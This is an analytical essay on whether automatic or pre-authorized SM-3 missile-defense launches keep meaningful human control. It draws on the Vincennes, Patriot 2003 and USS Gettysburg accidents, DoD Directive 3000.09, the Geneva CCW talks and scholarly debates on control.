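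Whether the sailors rejected a correct reading or never took it in, the people who were supposed to check the machine introduced the error. Preventing a repeat might require different fixes in each case. Sailors who rejected the reading might need more reason to trust the system, while sailors who never took it in might need a clearer display or fewer things to watch. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses the Vincennes as one of four cases in which flaws in how the military buys and develops software contributed to an accident. On that view, showing a correct number on a screen is not enough if the design makes it easy to miss under fire.

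In the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the error began with the machine. Patriot can operate in a semi-automatic mode, where a person must authorize each shot, or an automatic mode, where it fires unless someone intervenes. The Army came home from the first Gulf War very pleased with Patriot, but in 1992 Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode because he thought the software was too "brittle" to handle ambiguous tracks. The Army's 2002 guidance nevertheless made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn and colleagues (2024), and its training relied on rote drills.

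Scharre's *Army of None* says Patriot classified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Accounts differ on how much the crew contributed. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* concludes that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause this shootdown. But Kahn and colleagues (2024) write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. In those cases, requiring human approval did not prevent the shot.

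After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a chance to check targets before Patriot fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone brought them to ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for a possible engagement. Hawley explains that the officer either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired, and the missile destroyed the F/A-18.

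Like the key for the Fire Inhibit Switch on an Aegis ship, the launcher order holds back a system that is otherwise free to fire. Such a control protects people only if its operator knows what the rest of the system will do next. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley disagreed, arguing that the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

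**USS Gettysburg.** The best recent evidence comes from the Navy's investigation of the Gettysburg, released in December 2025. The cruiser was in charge of air defense for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea. On the night of December 21–22, 2024, the carrier's jets struck Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. As the last jets returned to the carrier, the cruiser fired an SM-2 missile at one F/A-18 and, about a minute later, fired a second missile at another. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

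The equipment had been failing for weeks. Link 16, which should have shown the jets' positions, was down for about three hours that evening. The system that electronically checks whether an aircraft is friendly had broken down repeatedly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have marked them as friendly. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored full coverage only shortly before firing.

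The crew believed that all friendly aircraft were already back aboard the carrier, and the query system had returned no reply, so an unidentified contact flying toward the strike group looked like a missile. A 1991 Navy training manual (quoted in Kahn et al., 2024) shows how easily this can happen. It warned that the query equipment could be faulty, but told crews with little time and no correct reply that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy."

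Bad equipment does not fully excuse the shot. The investigators found the captain's decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him. They concluded that he "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Inadequate training was part of the reason. The strike group's exercise had lasted two days, and an official described rushing through a list without time to fix what went wrong. The cruiser had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group.

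Some people may have correctly identified the jet as friendly. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the investigation came out, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain of three Aegis cruisers, says one operator aboard the cruiser had received a friendly reply from the jet and another had recognized its radar emissions. According to Eyer, the second operator reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the computer. He says someone on the carrier also radioed that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough. Eyer's account is unofficial, but it fits the Navy's finding of a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

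Command by negation also failed. For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the strike group's battle watch captain, who could have forbidden it, gave no order to hold or cease fire. An SM-3 crew with a three-minute window would have fired before then.

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Officials told reporters that the query system problem affected ships across the fleet, so a more careful crew on another ship could have received the same faulty information.

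### Why a ballistic missile is easier to recognize

Even a tiny error rate produces a large share of wrong targets when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, as it was for Patriot crews in 2003. Brookings, citing the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, reports nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. Patriot's two mistaken shots amounted to about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they were two of its 11 engagements by Hawley's count.

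Far fewer objects travel at the height where SM-3 works. An airliner cruises about 11 kilometers up at a quarter of a kilometer per second. The 1,000-kilometer missile in the earlier example climbs to 240 kilometers and travels at 2 kilometers per second or more while an SM-3 could hit it. No crew with a working radar should confuse the two. Hawley similarly compares Patriot with Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard ran almost by itself once someone gave permission, which he considers reasonable for its mission. Patriot's engineers borrowed Safeguard's automatic logic for the lower sky, where identification is much harder.

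The consequences of a mistake are also different. If interference produced a false missile track in space and the crew fired an SM-3 at it, the kinetic vehicle would find nothing to hit. The ship would lose an interceptor, but no aircraft would be in danger. The SM-6 is riskier because it works inside the atmosphere and can destroy aircraft. Firing one at a false ballistic track could, at least in principle, repeat the accident of April 2003.

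An SM-3 crew could still make errors similar to those in the two accidents. On the Gettysburg, sailors trusted equipment that had failed without their knowledge, and a crew firing on a remote track may not know that the distant radar is misaligned. On the Vincennes, sailors who expected an attack mistook an airliner for an attacking aircraft. An SM-3 crew warned of an attack might likewise fire at a satellite launch, or let a real missile pass if told to expect a satellite.

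### The mistakes that remain

The most serious mistake would probably be shooting at a space launch or another country's missile test. Such rockets rarely carry people, but their owner could treat the interception as an act of war. Human review helps most here when the captain knows that a government has announced the launch. It helps less with unannounced launches because the crew has only the same track as the computer.

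Wasting an interceptor is more likely, but it is usually serious only in a long raid.

Wrongly holding fire can do far more harm. A crew might distrust a correct track, wait for a better impact prediction or spend the engagement window arguing about the track's label. A computer fault can also leave a crew that decides to fire without an accurate track. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot computer that had run too long without a restart lost precision in tracking incoming missiles. Ding notes that specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but had not made it a priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long.

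Debris is mostly a concern for planners, because the crew can't steer the wreckage. A collision scatters fragments around the missile's path, and an interceptor that misses also falls back to the surface. But a needless shot at a missile bound for empty sea could drop debris where none would otherwise have fallen, so checking the impact point helps limit debris as well as save interceptors.

The lesson of the aircraft accidents is that crews should be slow to fire, because a wrong shot can kill hundreds of people. With SM-3, wrongly holding fire is usually the worse mistake, because it could let a missile destroy a city, whereas a wrong shot wastes a few interceptors. If the Navy applied the lesson of the Vincennes to every ballistic track, it could make its crews too cautious.

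### When a check is worth the time

The choice can be put as an inequality. Let q be the share of the computer's proposed shots that are wrong, c the chance that a person stops a wrong one, and w the chance that the person stops a right one or delays it past the deadline. If a wrong shot costs A and a missed right shot costs B, checking is worthwhile when

q × c × A > (1 − q) × w × B

Suppose the computer proposes 100 shots and two are wrong. A person who catches 90 percent of the wrong shots and blocks 5 percent of the right ones stops an average of 1.8 wrong shots and 4.9 right ones. Checking helps only if a wrong shot does at least 2.7 times as much harm as blocking a right one. That could be true when the wrong shot would hit an airliner, but not when it would only waste an SM-3. If the person blocks only 1 percent of the right shots, checking helps even when a wrong shot does a little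 over half as much harm as blocking a right one.

Montgomery argues that policymakers who insist on human judgment rely on outdated assumptions about how much time is available and take for granted that people judge better than machines. She thinks automation could improve both a ship's defense and its ability to spare civilians, provided that people understand how the system reaches its decisions. The Vincennes incident supports her view, since the Aegis system's picture of the situation was more accurate than the crew's. Bode and Watts (2021) are far more critical of automation, but they also doubt that operators can do the job. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defense systems, they conclude that automation has left people with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

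Hawley's account of brittle software supports keeping people involved, because programs handle the situations their designers foresaw and somebody has to deal with the rest. He adds that operators can do this only with enough time and expertise, and he thinks ballistic missile engagements move too fast for people to control each step directly. His experience is with Patriot, which fires at missiles late in their flight. An SM-3 crew with three minutes doesn't need to control each step to stop a launch that makes no sense.

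The time a check takes also matters less for SM-3. If the crew has a solution at 2.5 minutes and must fire by 5.5, they can spend 20 seconds checking a single missile, launch at 2.9 minutes, and still make the intercept. In a raid of ten missiles, checking each one separately would take longer than the whole window. Against a maneuvering missile aimed at the ship, with about seven seconds to fire, even one check would take too long. The Navy could therefore sensibly require approval for a lone SM-3 shot and still let the crew rely on a tested rule in the other two cases.

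CNA, an American research organization that analyzes military operations, studied recent battlefields and concluded that human control over the final decision to fire would not adequately protect civilians. It therefore warns against concentrating on that decision. The Gettysburg incident fits this argument, because by the time the captain had to decide, others had already missed chances to repair the query system, tell the sailors on watch about the fault and train the ship with the carrier's aircraft.

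None of these sources measures how often a trained Aegis crew would stop a good SM-3 shot or approve a bad one. The Navy could find out in a simulator by mixing satellite launches, foreign tests and harmless missiles with attacks, without telling the crew which to expect. Crews would have to hold fire on 59 harmless tracks in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they shoot at fewer than one in twenty.

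## What American policy and the United Nations talks require

Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy doesn't require a person to approve each launch, although Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often cite such a rule. The policy they have in mind is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers how the military designs, buys, tests and uses weapons that can do some of their own targeting. Scharre led the working group that drafted the first edition in 2012.

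The directive doesn't mention Aegis, but its definitions are precise enough to show which category an SM-3 launch probably belongs in, although the Pentagon's lawyers may read them differently.

### Who selects the target

An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." An operator-supervised autonomous weapon lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

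In a semi-autonomous weapon, the computer may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and guide the missile at the end of its flight. The operator only has to keep control over the decision to select the target.

Suppose a sailor approves two SM-3s against the missile flying from launch area K to port P. Aegis labeled the track hostile, computed the firing solution and recommended when to fire, and the kinetic vehicle will steer itself at the end. The launch is still semi-autonomous because the sailor chose to attack that track. The definition doesn't depend on how carefully the sailor made that choice, so approving every recommendation within a second satisfies it as well as spending a minute checking the impact point.

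The kinetic vehicle's seeker complicates this slightly because it finds the target after launch, when the warhead may be flying among debris and decoys. The directive treats missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only targets the operator selected. It also lets an operator select a specific group, such as a particular flight of aircraft. A warhead and the objects released with it could reasonably count as one group, so the shot would stay semi-autonomous even though the seeker picks the object to hit.

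If the captain has activated a rule to fire at any track meeting the four criteria, the captain has described a class of targets. Under the directive, a general class is not a specific target group, so the computer selects the individual missile and the launch is autonomous. It is also operator-supervised if the crew can stop it in time. They could stop it before launch with the Fire Inhibit Switch, and perhaps afterward by destroying the interceptor, though not in the last seconds of its flight.

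| | A sailor approves the shot | An activated rule fires |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the individual missile | The sailor | The computer |
| What the captain selected beforehand | Nothing that counts as a target | A class of targets |
| Category | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous, if the crew can stop it in time |

The officer's key makes the boundary less clear. If one missile is on the screen and the officer turns the key so the computer can fire at it under the rule, the officer has arguably selected that missile. If the officer leaves the key turned during a raid, the computer selects every missile that arrives afterward, even though the equipment and the rule are the same. The words "once activated" don't settle whether turning the key activates the weapon or is itself the operator's intervention.

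Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous in determining whether it needs senior approval. A ship with Auto-Special available would fall into that group even if its captain required consent for every shot. This applies to Aegis as a whole rather than to the SM-3 specifically, because no public source establishes that the automatic setting can launch an SM-3.

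### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that weapons in both categories must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not "appropriate".

The wording allows judgment to be exercised in advance, because it names commanders as well as operators and refers to the use of force in general rather than to each shot. A captain who reviews a rule for port P, tests it and decides when to activate it is exercising judgment over the use of force. Under the same standard, the Navy could require approval for a lone missile, when the crew has three minutes, and accept an automatic rule when ten missiles arrive together.

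A standard this flexible can't rule out much by itself, so the detailed requirements are more useful. The display must make clear which actions the crew has to perform and which the system will perform, and it must give clear feedback on the system's status. The services must certify that operators have been trained, and testers must check the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

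Several accidents described earlier involved failures of this kind. The Patriot officer in April 2003 didn't realize that readying the launchers would let the system fire, and the Gettysburg's sailors didn't know that their identification equipment had failed. People took part in both decisions, so a rule requiring human approval would have changed little. A display that met the directive's standard might have helped more.

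The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to end the engagement or request the operator's input. If every data link failed during an engage-on-remote shot, the directive would require some way to break off the engagement or return the decision to the crew, although the crew might have no more information than the computer.

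The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't mean to target. A rule that led Aegis to fire at a satellite launch would cause one. The directive calls for the military to reduce such mistakes to "acceptable levels" while still meeting its objectives, and specifically rules out minimizing risk by never firing. This suits ballistic missile defense, where failing to fire at a real missile is usually the worse error.

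### The exemption for defense against sudden or massed attacks

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, while the third official changes. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

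Some defensive weapons are exempt from this review. To qualify, a weapon must meet all of these conditions:

1. An operator supervises it.
2. It selects and engages equipment, not people.
3. It provides local defense against attempted "time-critical or saturation attacks."
4. It protects either an installation with personnel or a platform, such as a ship, with people on board.

The Department of Defense's 2012 edition covered only the static defense of manned installations and the onboard defense of manned platforms. The 2023 edition added networked defense, in which the weapon may be away from the place it protects. That change matters for a ship firing an SM-3 to protect something hundreds of kilometers away.

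| What an automatic rule would protect | Does the exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| The ship itself, with SM-6 | Yes |
| A nearby carrier | Yes, as networked defense of a platform with people on board |
| An air base such as Incirlik | Probably, as networked defense of an installation |
| A city | Unclear |

The directive does not define "installation with personnel", "local defense" or "time-critical". Calling a city an "installation with personnel" stretches the phrase. "Local defense" is also an odd description of a destroyer in the eastern Mediterranean protecting Israel, although the addition of networked defense suggests that the drafters no longer meant "local" in a narrow sense. A three-minute window is probably "time-critical", but ten minutes against a missile with a 3,000-kilometer range is a less certain case.

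The distinction could affect how officers use a weapon the Navy already has. Regional commanders must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon for purposes outside the exemption without specific approval. If defending the city falls outside the exemption, a commander would need senior approval before letting an automatic rule fire SM-3s for that purpose. Without that approval, a sailor could still authorize each shot.

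A weapon exempt from the senior review must still meet the directive's other requirements, including those for human judgment, legal review and testing. The Pentagon is also supposed to document its finding that a weapon is exempt. No such document for Aegis is public, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how the department interprets the rule.

Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to limit waivers. They also noted that the new definition of an autonomous weapon had dropped the word "human" before "operator". This makes little practical difference, because the directive defines an operator as a person. Transparency would matter more, but even fully transparent reviews would reveal little about a weapon that is exempt from review.

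### The order to revise the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the secretary of defense, 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09. The secretary must then review the directive every year.

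In late July, Just Security, a website on law and national security, described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 edition remains the best public guide to the rules.

The memorandum requires the update to support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It also calls for AI systems to be controllable, defining this as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed." It doesn't prescribe new definitions or a new standard of human judgment.

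This is a looser test than the directive's definition of a supervised weapon, which requires that operators be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Suppose the system, following an automatic rule, fires at a satellite launch. A crew that notices the mistake afterward and rewrites the rule has taken corrective action, but too late to save the satellite. If the Pentagon replaced the older test with the newer one, the crew's ability to stop a shot in progress would matter less. The memorandum does not order that change, and the two tests could easily coexist.

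The Council on Foreign Relations fairly describes the memorandum's general approach as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. However, the sentence that holds commanders accountable is about free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, and doesn't cover responsibility for a mistaken launch. The captain of an Aegis ship was already accountable for every missile fired.

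The update could affect missile defense most by changing what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. C2BMC combines sensor data and chooses which tracks to forward to a ship. The software that picks a preferred shooter among several ships comes closer to the decision to fire. Under a broad definition, the Pentagon might have to review both as parts of an autonomous weapon, even when a sailor gives the final order. The choices that shape what the sailor sees would then get more scrutiny.

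Just Security argues for a more modest revision that tightens the directive's definitions, because people routinely confuse the existing categories. The case of the officer's key supports this, since a sentence explaining what "activated" means would help a captain more than a new category would.

Congress may also set rules. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A committee then approved the provision, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but committee approval doesn't make it law. Such a rule might have little effect on SM-3, since the interceptor strikes an uncrewed object in space.

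### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. A new protocol would bind only the countries that accepted it.

A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. In a May 2025 draft, the group's chair described an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon does, as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human user intervening in those tasks. An SM-3 launched by an automatic rule would fit that description, but one launched with a sailor's consent probably would not. The chair also called for human judgment and control appropriate to the context. American diplomats have generally preferred the word "judgment"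 alone, because "control" can suggest that a person must direct the weapon throughout the attack.

The treaty's members met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for November 16 to 20, 2026. Before the meeting, Travers (2026) wrote in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that members would discuss what could form the basis of a future agreement. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

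Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Early on Saturday, November 21, it refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument." *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

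日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the experts will keep drafting until 2028. They will also recommend whether the text should be legally binding. Løvold, who clearly wanted a treaty, says the planned instrument has no clear content or settled legal status, and warns that opponents could delay a binding protocol again at a later meeting.

The conference therefore changed nothing for Aegis crews. The existing law of war still applies, and the United States has no new treaty obligation to keep a person in each launch decision. It is unsettled whether a future agreement would exempt defenses against incoming missiles. An exemption limited to a ship defending itself would not cover most SM-3 shots, which protect someone else.

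### The Red Cross limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross published more specific proposals in May 2021. It wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target, the duration and area of operation, the number of attacks, and the situations in which militaries use them. It also wants people to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

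The Red Cross calls the stored description that triggers an attack a "target profile". The invented rule for port P is an example. A captain who activates it knows what kind of object will trigger it, but not which missile will do so, when, or exactly where.

The Red Cross suggests limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, and a ballistic missile carrying a warhead clearly qualifies. But the rule for identifying a missile relies on its speed, height and path, which a satellite launch can briefly match.

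**Duration.** Whether the system meets a time limit depends on whether the limit applies to a single engagement, which is over within minutes, or to the whole time the rule is active, which may be much longer. A rule left active throughout the Mason's months within range of Houthi weapons would be hard to call limited. A captain could meet a strict limit by activating the rule only when intelligence warns of an attack, but might then activate it too late. Japan's order of May 2023, which expired after two weeks, shows that a fixed period is workable when the launch dates are known.

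A limit on geographic area is hardest for SM-3 to meet. The path from K to P is 1,000 kilometers long, and the intercept may take place above a country that has no part in the war. The rule applies only to missiles that start in K and head for P, but that still covers a very large area. A limit of a few dozen kilometers around the ship would allow a terminal shot with SM-6 but exclude almost every SM-3 engagement.

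A small area isn't necessarily safer, however, because an SM-6 shot puts aircraft at more risk than an SM-3 intercept in space. The Red Cross addresses this risk with its limit on situations, and gives the absence of civilians as an example. SM-3 is the better candidate for an automatic rule when judged by who could be hurt at the point of intercept. Falling debris weakens that advantage, because it may land far from the ship and outside the area the crew can observe.

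**Number of attacks.** A rule can't fire more interceptors than the ship carries, but a fault could still use them all up. If it produced six false tracks, a rule assigning two SM-3s to each could exhaust a supply of 12. A captain could limit the waste by requiring fresh approval after every four launches, but in a raid of ten missiles the crew would have to renew that approval repeatedly within the same three minutes.

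## Whether authority given in advance amounts to meaningful human control

People can give authority in advance in two ways. A superior can authorize a ship's captain to fire without asking again, so a person still decides on each shot. A captain can also activate a rule that lets the computer fire without anyone having to decide on each shot. American doctrine allows captains to hold the first kind of authority in ballistic missile defense. Aegis also has an automatic setting, though no public source shows a crew using it with SM-3.

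Meaningful human control is the disputed standard that people must sufficiently understand and influence a weapon's use of force. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in 2013. The group asked for information about the target and the likely effects of an attack, a positive action by a person to start it, and accountability for the outcome. A captain who orders a shot under standing authority can meet all these requirements. When the system fires automatically under a preset rule, no person takes a positive action to start the attack, unless activating the rule counts as one.

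The political scientist Ingvild Bode, writing for the Dutch research center HCSS (2025), calls sufficient human control over the use of force "a recognised governance principle". Governments and scholars still disagree about how much control is sufficient.

### How much control is enough

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, set a very high standard for meaningful human control. It required a commander to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to abort the attack quickly. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) objected that soldiers have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a thrown rock cannot be called back.

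They propose a lower standard, under which operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. Testing and training must also give them effective control. A person who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on would not meet this standard, because they have no meaningful control over the weapon even though they fire it.

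In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard for all weapons. They want human control to keep malfunctions from harming civilians, make it possible to hold someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions affecting people's lives and property. How much control that takes depends on the weapon's mission, surroundings and capabilities. They distinguish five levels of human control, which correspond roughly to the Aegis settings.

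| Level | Who does what | Closest Aegis setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Manual |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Semi-Auto |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | Auto SM |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | Auto-Special |
| 5 | A program attacks on goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement | None with a crew on watch |

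Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2 by default and let governments agree on exceptions. They might accept level 4, but only for exclusively defensive weapons such as Israel's Iron Dome, and they rule out level 5. An automatic SM-3 rule protecting a city would seem to qualify for level 4 if the crew could stop it in practice.

The argument that such a rule leaves people in control has four premises:

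1. People choose the targets, the area and the period beforehand.
2. The target is a munition.
3. The crew understands the system and can stop it.
4. A named commander answers for the result.

### Choosing the targets beforehand

Wood (2026), a philosopher, argues that people can control a weapon through limits they set before using it. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and places control in the policy loop. For example, someone who sets an office thermostat in the morning controls the temperature all day without touching it again. Wood's military example is an anti-tank weapon that can't distinguish a tank from a bulldozer. Its users can still control what it hits by keeping it away from farms and construction sites, or by using it at night, when enemy tanks are out but farmers are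 not.

The invented rule for port P works the same way, by specifying a launch area, speed, altitude and 20-kilometer circle. But a captain who activates it has chosen only a description of a target, possibly before anyone has launched a missile that fits it. Amoroso and Tamburrini find a similar gap in Brimstone, a British missile that can search for vehicles inside a box its operator designates. The operator has reason to think the box contains targets, but the missile selects what to hit. They conclude that limits on area and time are enough only if they are so tight that every targeting decision can be reliably traced to a person.

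The rule for port P comes closer to meeting that condition than Brimstone does, even though it covers a path 1,000 kilometers long. The number of harmless objects that could fit the description matters more than the size of the area. Civilian vehicles may share a road with military ones, but apart from a space launch or a missile test, almost nothing harmless climbs above 100 kilometers from area K and heads for the port.

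The length of time matters too. Suppose a harmless object that fits the rule appears once every 200 days on average. If the rule is active for t days, the chance that it meets at least one is

1 − e^(−t/200)

The probability is 0.5 percent over one day, 7 percent over two weeks and 63 percent over 200 days. A captain has a fair idea of what the rule will fire at when activating it for a dangerous night, but not when leaving it on for a whole deployment.

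Wood also answers a more demanding theory by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in which a system under meaningful control must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. A thermostat can't detect that a visitor has a medical condition and needs a warm room, but Wood replies that its owner still controls it and is at fault for forgetting the visitor. By that reasoning, a captain who leaves the rule active after a foreign government announces a satellite launch has control but has used it badly.

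The reply is consistent, but it sets a very low standard for control. Wood accepts that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land. A government that wants to prevent bad shots, as well as assign blame for them, needs a higher standard. Wood assumes that users act in good faith and respond sensibly to a weapon's limits, and he recommends tailoring the settings to each mission. His case for the port P rule therefore depends on the quality of the ship's latest review of that rule.

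### A target with nobody aboard

Much of the moral case against autonomous weapons is about machines that kill people, so it does not apply when the target is a warhead. A machine might fail to recognize that a soldier is surrendering, and many critics think that leaving the decision to kill to a machine denies the victim's dignity.

However, the computer fires at whatever meets the description, which may not be a warhead. With SM-3, a mistaken target would most likely be a rocket launching a satellite, with nobody aboard. It is much less safe to assume that nobody is aboard with SM-6, which can hit aircraft.

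Authority given in advance also affects people on the ground. In the earlier raid, a ship with 12 SM-3s faced ten missiles, and firing two interceptors at some missiles left none for others. A rule that allocates interceptors this way helps determine which town a warhead hits. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a moral agent to make decisions that affect people's lives, and this allocation is such a decision even though nobody is aboard the missiles.

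By ranking the places to defend, planners arguably decided in advance how to ration interceptors. They had more time than any crew would have, and probably a better view of the campaign. But a ranking alone doesn't settle how to allocate interceptors. If the planners also supplied weights, they did make that decision. If the software simply engages missiles in the order they appear, nobody may have considered which town would go undefended. The fact that nobody is aboard the target is a good reason to let a computer fire, but not to let it ration interceptors without instructions.

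### Understanding the system and stopping it

Scharre told Army AL&T that Aegis and Patriot are not flawless, but that people can immediately reassert control over them after an accident. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with such supervised defensive systems. People control each system by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to activate it, and watching it so that they can turn it off.

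Bode and Watts think this supervision has become "meaningless" in two senses. The systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate, and decades of handing tasks to machines have reduced what people mean by control. They set three conditions for the moment of use. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's choices. They should also be able to abort the attack.

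Deveraux (2026), who supports autonomous weapons, calls Aegis one of the most successful examples of people and machines working as a team in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph. But he also warns that speed and automation bias may make human involvement during an engagement less meaningful "than advertised". Scharre has compared such teams to a centaur, with a human head directing an animal's body, while Deveraux cites two philosophers who prefer the minotaur, with the machine as the head. Deveraux concludes that the most important human work comes before the engagement, when people set the limits, position the weapon and decide to activate it.

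Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, likewise looks for control across a weapon's whole life, from design through operational planning to the engagement. She doubts that supervision alone is enough, because operators may be too slow in a fast fight and too bored during a long wait. Design also affects their judgment. They may respond differently to a display that reports a 95 percent chance that a target is hostile than to one that stresses the 5 percent chance that it isn't.

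Bode and Watts accept that design and planning matter, but they see the interaction between person and machine at the point of use as decisive. Bode returned to this at a UN meeting in June 2026. In *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)* (Bode, 2026), she calls human agency an under-recognized part of control and applies the idea to deployment and use.

With SM-3, the crew's control depends largely on how much time they have. In the example with a three-minute window, a trained crew could understand a single engagement and stop it. But they could also approve the shot themselves, so they wouldn't need an automatic rule. The rule is most useful when the crew is least able to intervene, as in a raid of ten missiles or when the launch window for SM-6 is only seconds long.

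Horowitz and Scharre can argue that control has never required the power to recall a weapon, as long as trained people understand how it will behave. That argument is fair for a weapon with a long record in similar conditions, but for a large ballistic missile raid, the public testing record is too limited to give a crew that understanding.

Deveraux's alternative is for the Pentagon to define the "loop" as everything people decide about a weapon's design and use, so that no weapon could be outside human control. That definition would give a captain no guidance, because every weapon would satisfy it. He also calls for certified operators, clear authority to activate the weapon, restrictions suited to the mission, and accountability when something goes wrong. These more specific requirements are useful because a ship can fail to meet them.

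*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command". It defines control as direct oversight of a system by an operator who can intervene. "Command" better describes what a captain does when activating a rule days before an attack, but using that word doesn't show that the captain knew enough to activate the rule.

### Someone to answer for the result

The Navy holds the captain accountable for every missile the ship fires. This seems to close what lawyers call the accountability gap, in which a weapon hits the wrong target and nobody is responsible. Horowitz and Scharre cite the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a real example of the gap.

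Amoroso and Tamburrini explain how a weapon can cause harm for which no one can be convicted of a crime. Commanders, programmers, manufacturers and the officials who reviewed the weapon can each say that their part was small and that they could not have predicted the result. A conviction usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and perhaps none of them had any of these.

Suppose a ship, firing under an automatic rule for port P, destroys a rocket carrying a satellite. The foreign government had announced the launch the day before, but the staff ashore never forwarded the notice. The ship's doctrine review board had not required the predicted impact point to stay still, and the captain had not asked about planned launches before leaving the rule on. Horowitz and Scharre would hold each person responsible for their own part. The Navy's practice is to hold the captain responsible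 for the whole result, which guarantees that somebody answers for it but may punish the captain for failing to act on a fact that only the staff ashore knew.

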